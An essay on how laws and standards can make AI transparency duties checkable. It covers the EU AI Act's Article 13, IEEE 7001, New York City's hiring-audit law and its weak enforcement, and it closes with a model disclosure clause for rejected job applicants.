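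In 21 pages of non-binding guidance, the Federal Reserve asks banks to arrange "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by independent people with enough skill and influence to get it changed. An explanation method too unreliable to prove compliance with a strict rule can still help these reviewers, who can combine it with other inconclusive evidence. O'Shaughnessy reports the view that this approach suits banking because neither banks nor regulators gain from faulty models. It would probably work less well where a company profits from a model's faults.

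Colorado's regulator oversees hundreds of insurers with a small staff, so it could hardly judge technical explanations from all of them. Early discussions of the detailed rules focused instead on testing outcomes. Insurers do not usually record race, but they can estimate it from names and addresses and then compare how their models treat different racial groups. Explanations would mainly help an insurer work out why it failed the test. The law keeps insurers' filings confidential, which protects customers' privacy but means the public must rely on the regulator to notice problems.

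A European Commission proposal, withdrawn in 2025, would have put companies with opaque systems at a disadvantage in court. Someone who sues normally has to prove both that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult without access to the system. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence. In some cases, once the claimant had proved a fault and shown that it was reasonably likely to have caused the harm, the company would have had to prove that the fault did not cause the harm, which would have been easier with good records.

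Idaho's bill originally would have banned pretrial tools that were not "free from bias" and required that tools be open to inspection. Legislators disagreed about what bias was, who would test for it and whether Idaho had a problem, and the bill only narrowly left committee. It passed almost unanimously after the ban was removed. Under the law, developers may not use trade secrecy to avoid inspection. After three and a half years, O'Shaughnessy found little sign of the law's effects apart from one successful request for records by a national campaign group. There may have been little to expose, because the state's largest county was using a simple questionnaire.

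Idaho's legislators needed no technical expertise to write the law, but someone else now has to examine the files, and the law provides no money for this. O'Shaughnessy advises policymakers to state whom an explanation is for, what it should achieve and whether it covers the data as well as the model. They should also ask whether the companies concerned have their own reasons to act in good faith. If so, flexible guidance may be enough, but otherwise a vague duty leaves the interpretation to those with the most reason to read it narrowly.

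### "Sufficiently transparent"

Article 13 of the EU AI Act shows how difficult it is to draft a transparency requirement. It covers high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants. Their operation must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use ..." (European Commission, *Article 13*). This is much better than a bare demand for transparency because it specifies an audience, the organisations that use the system, and what they should be able to do.

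The article also requires the provider to supply each system with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, and any known circumstances that could make it less accurate or endanger people's health, safety or rights. They must also cover human oversight and maintenance. An inspector could use much of this as a checklist.

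The difficulty is that four of the seven items the article lists under the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". These four are how the system can help explain its output, how well it performs for particular groups, what data it needs or learned from, and how to interpret its results. For someone worried about discrimination, they are among the most important on the list.

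Suppose two companies sell software that ranks CVs, and each program matches experienced recruiters' choices 85% of the time. One company's instructions give only that figure. The other's also give separate figures for men (91%) and women (79%). The first company could argue that separate figures were not "appropriate" for a general-purpose ranking tool. A court might well disagree, but employers could use the program for years before anyone brought a case.

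The vague wording is reasonably defensible because the same article applies to hiring software, medical devices and systems at border crossings, and no single list of figures would suit them all. The EU planned to put general requirements in the law and leave the detail to technical standards. If the EU has officially published a standard's reference for this purpose, a company that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

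However, the standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this as one reason for postponing the requirements from August 2026. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive fields that the act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying the article.

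Systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of a given type and model, so an employer could buy a program in 2029 without Article 13 instructions if the provider first sold it before that date and had not significantly changed its design since. Frequent updates may end the exemption for many programs, depending on how "significant" is interpreted. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

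### What technical standards add

Two standards deal directly with transparency. IEEE 7001, from the engineers' association IEEE, grades it. The standard distinguishes several audiences, including users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses, and gives each its own scale from 0 to 5. Winfield and colleagues, who worked on the standard, set out the levels for users in *IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency* (2021):

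1. The user gets a manual with examples of how the system will behave.
2. The user can practise with interactive training material.
3. The user can ask why the system just did something and get a short, immediate answer.
4. The user can ask what the system would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

A hospital could write "level 3 for users" into a contract, and an inspector could check compliance by asking the system a question. A system can also score 4 for users and 1 for accident investigators, which a single rating would hide. But the levels grade the kinds of explanation a system offers more than their quality. A care robot that promptly gives a misleading reason for its last action still has the function that level 3 describes. The standard also leaves others to decide which level a particular use requires.

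ISO/IEC 12792, a 2025 taxonomy from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, names and defines the items of information that someone might want about an AI system, from the setting in which people use it down to the model and its data sets. Shared definitions help because two companies that both disclose "training data" may otherwise mean quite different things. But the taxonomy only provides a vocabulary, so a company could use every term correctly and still disclose very little.

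O'Shaughnessy hoped that standards would group similar uses of AI under a few sets of requirements, from which a regulator without much technical expertise could choose. Together, IEEE 7001 and ISO/IEC 12792 partly achieve this, because a regulator could use them to specify an audience, a level and a list of items. The regulator would still have to decide whether, for example, sellers of hiring software must publish separate results for men and women. That is a political decision, and if a legislature leaves it to a standard, the committee that writes the standard will make it.

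Günther and colleagues suggest explanation cards as another way to make the AI Act's demands more concrete. On a card, a provider states what readers can and cannot conclude from an explanation, which they argue could help companies meet some of the Act's transparency duties. An inspector can test a statement such as "this advice holds for any savings above 100 Deutschmarks" on the model itself, but cannot do the same with the Act's phrase "sufficiently transparent".

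### What older disclosure laws achieved

Governments required disclosures such as food labels and loan terms long before AI. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared such policies and concluded that disclosure works when the information becomes part of decisions people already make. People have to get the information when they choose, in a form they can use, and the organisation that disclosed it has to notice their response and change its behaviour.

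One of their best-known examples is restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. From 1998, restaurants had to post the grade from their latest inspection, usually an A, B or C, at the entrance. Diners didn't need to look anything up or understand how inspectors work, and they could easily eat somewhere else if the grade put them off. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, that customers responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

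The last finding has not held up. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined it in 2019 with better data and found a similar fall in illness in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness would have dropped afterwards anyway. The grades are still a good model of how to present information to people, but they are weak evidence that doing so improves health.

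In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and readers notice it, understand it and use it in an unfamiliar decision. Most people don't want to study such decisions. They might manage one form on its own, but each new notice competes with hundreds of others. Lawmakers like disclosure anyway because it looks helpful, costs the government little and offends almost nobody. The near-unanimous vote in Idaho closely fits that description.

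Their criticism is about disclosure meant to help ordinary people choose. It applies much less to information for regulators, journalists and lawyers, who read such documents for a living. It also applies less when readers have a specific reason to care. Few people read a lender's general terms, but someone who has just been refused a mortgage is likely to read a short letter explaining why.

The two books disagree about how often disclosure succeeds, but both give anyone drafting a law or standard reason to ask what readers will do with the information. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade can eat elsewhere, but a job applicant who learns that an employer's software favours men may have nowhere else to apply.

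### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, tested a fairly specific duty. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the nation. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarises the main duties: an employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates.

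The audit's main figure is an impact ratio, which divides the rate at which the tool selects members of one group by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's ratio is 0.75. The law does not forbid employers to use a tool with a low ratio, but relies on publication to discourage them from doing so.

In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues published *Null Compliance*, a study of whether employers were obeying the law. 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might, and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices.

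The 95% of employers that posted no audit were not necessarily breaking the law, because an employer without a covered tool does not have to post anything. If 40% of the 391 employers used covered tools, about 156 should have posted audits, and the 18 that did were only 12% of those. If 5% used them, about 20 should have, and nearly all complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit does not show whether an employer complied.

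Employers also have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 30%, and the interview and work experience 35% each, the law does not apply, even though a low score could easily keep a good candidate from getting the job. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to tell anyone what it decided. The weights it states may also be more precise than the ones its recruiters use in practice.

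It also has reasons to judge in its own favour. An audit ratio of 0.75 falls below the four-fifths rule of thumb long used in American discrimination cases, so publishing it could lead to a lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day can count as a separate violation, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer to risk the fine.

The city did little to change that calculation. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance,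 where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The auditors made 13 recommendations.

According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. This is a fault in the design as well as the enforcement. Applicants who do not know that software screened them cannot complain about not being told, so a system that relies on complaints will miss employers who disclose nothing.

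The city has since become more active. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Better inspectors will find more missing audits, but they will still have to argue with each employer about whether its tool was covered.

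### A clause that an inspector can check

Suppose a draft law contains the sentence "A system used in hiring shall be transparent." Information is transparent only to a particular audience and for a particular purpose, so before fixing the sentence, the drafter must decide what question the information should answer and for whom. The version below is for rejected applicants. Its figures are illustrative, but a real clause would need figures too.

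| Part | Wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The employer must tell the applicant what part software played in the rejection and which facts it used. | An answer to an easier question, such as how accurate the software is overall |
| Audience | The duty is owed to every applicant rejected after software scored, ranked or filtered applications for the job. | An employer deciding that its software did not matter enough to count |
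| Content | The letter names the software and its provider, the result, the applicant's data and up to four facts that lowered the result most, compared with applicants who narrowly passed. It also states what the applicant cannot conclude from them. | Stock phrases, a conveniently chosen comparison and false confidence |
| Timing | The letter arrives with the rejection. The employer answers any correction within 14 days and keeps the records for two years. | Applicants having to know that they should ask, and evidence disappearing before they can use it |
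| Form | The letter is one page in plain language. Before using the format, the employer shows a sample to 50 ordinary readers, and at least 40 must find an error planted in the data. | Notices on web pages that nobody visits, and letters that nobody can follow |
| Exceptions | The employer may withhold other people's data and the answers to test questions. It must tell the applicant that it has done so and send the full text to the regulator. | A general claim of trade secrecy |
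| Check | Every employer with more than 100 staff files a yearly list of its hiring software, or a signed statement that it uses none. The regulator inspects a random sample of both groups. | Silence that could mean either obedience or defiance |
| Penalty | The employer pays a fixed sum for each applicant it failed to inform, and much more for a false statement to the regulator. | Fines that cost less than compliance |

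New York most obviously lacked the signed statement. Signing one takes an honest employer a few minutes a year, and the regulator learns how many employers claim to be outside the law. It also turns a private judgement about coverage into a claim that can be false. Defining the audience by what the software does, rather than by how much weight it carries, leaves less to argue about. The clause then also covers trivial uses, such as a program that removes applicants who left the form blank, but sending those applicants a short letter does little harm.

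An inspector can check the reasons as well as the paperwork. For example, if a letter attributes a poor result to a two-year gap in employment, the inspector can rerun the software without the gap and see whether the result improves. The employer therefore has to keep the version of the software it used, which is one purpose of the two-year rule.

The fine needed to deter violations depends on how often inspectors visit and how many violations they notice. Suppose the letters cost an employer $40,000 a year and every inspection catches an employer who sends none. If the regulator visits one employer in 100 each year, an employer who considers only money will comply only when the fine exceeds $4 million. If it visits one in ten, the threshold falls to $400,000. But if inspectors on those more frequent visits notice only one violation in 17, the threshold rises to $6.8 million. Few legislatures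 would approve such a fine for a missing letter, so funding competent inspectors is likely to achieve more than setting a very high maximum penalty.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider would probably object that someone who applies for 100 jobs will now get 100 letters. That is a fair worry, so the clause limits the length of the letters and requires none for people who got the job. A common format would also let an applicant, or a free adviser, compare the letters. They could see, for example, that 35 of 40 rejections came from employers with the same software, and that all 35 letters listed the same wrong date.

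A clause this detailed may become outdated, because AI and the methods of explaining it change faster than legislation, as O'Shaughnessy warns. The statute could specify the question, the audience, the check and the penalty, which depend little on technology. A standard that the regulator reviews every two years could set the method for picking the four facts. If the standard is late, the employer should still have to send the rest of the letter.

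Like any account of a single decision, the letter would not reveal discrimination, so discrimination needs a separate clause. That clause could require employers to send the regulator their software's selection rates for each group every year, whether or not they think the software decided anything, and let the regulator publish them. Employers who fear that a bad figure will be used against them could then no longer avoid that risk by staying silent.
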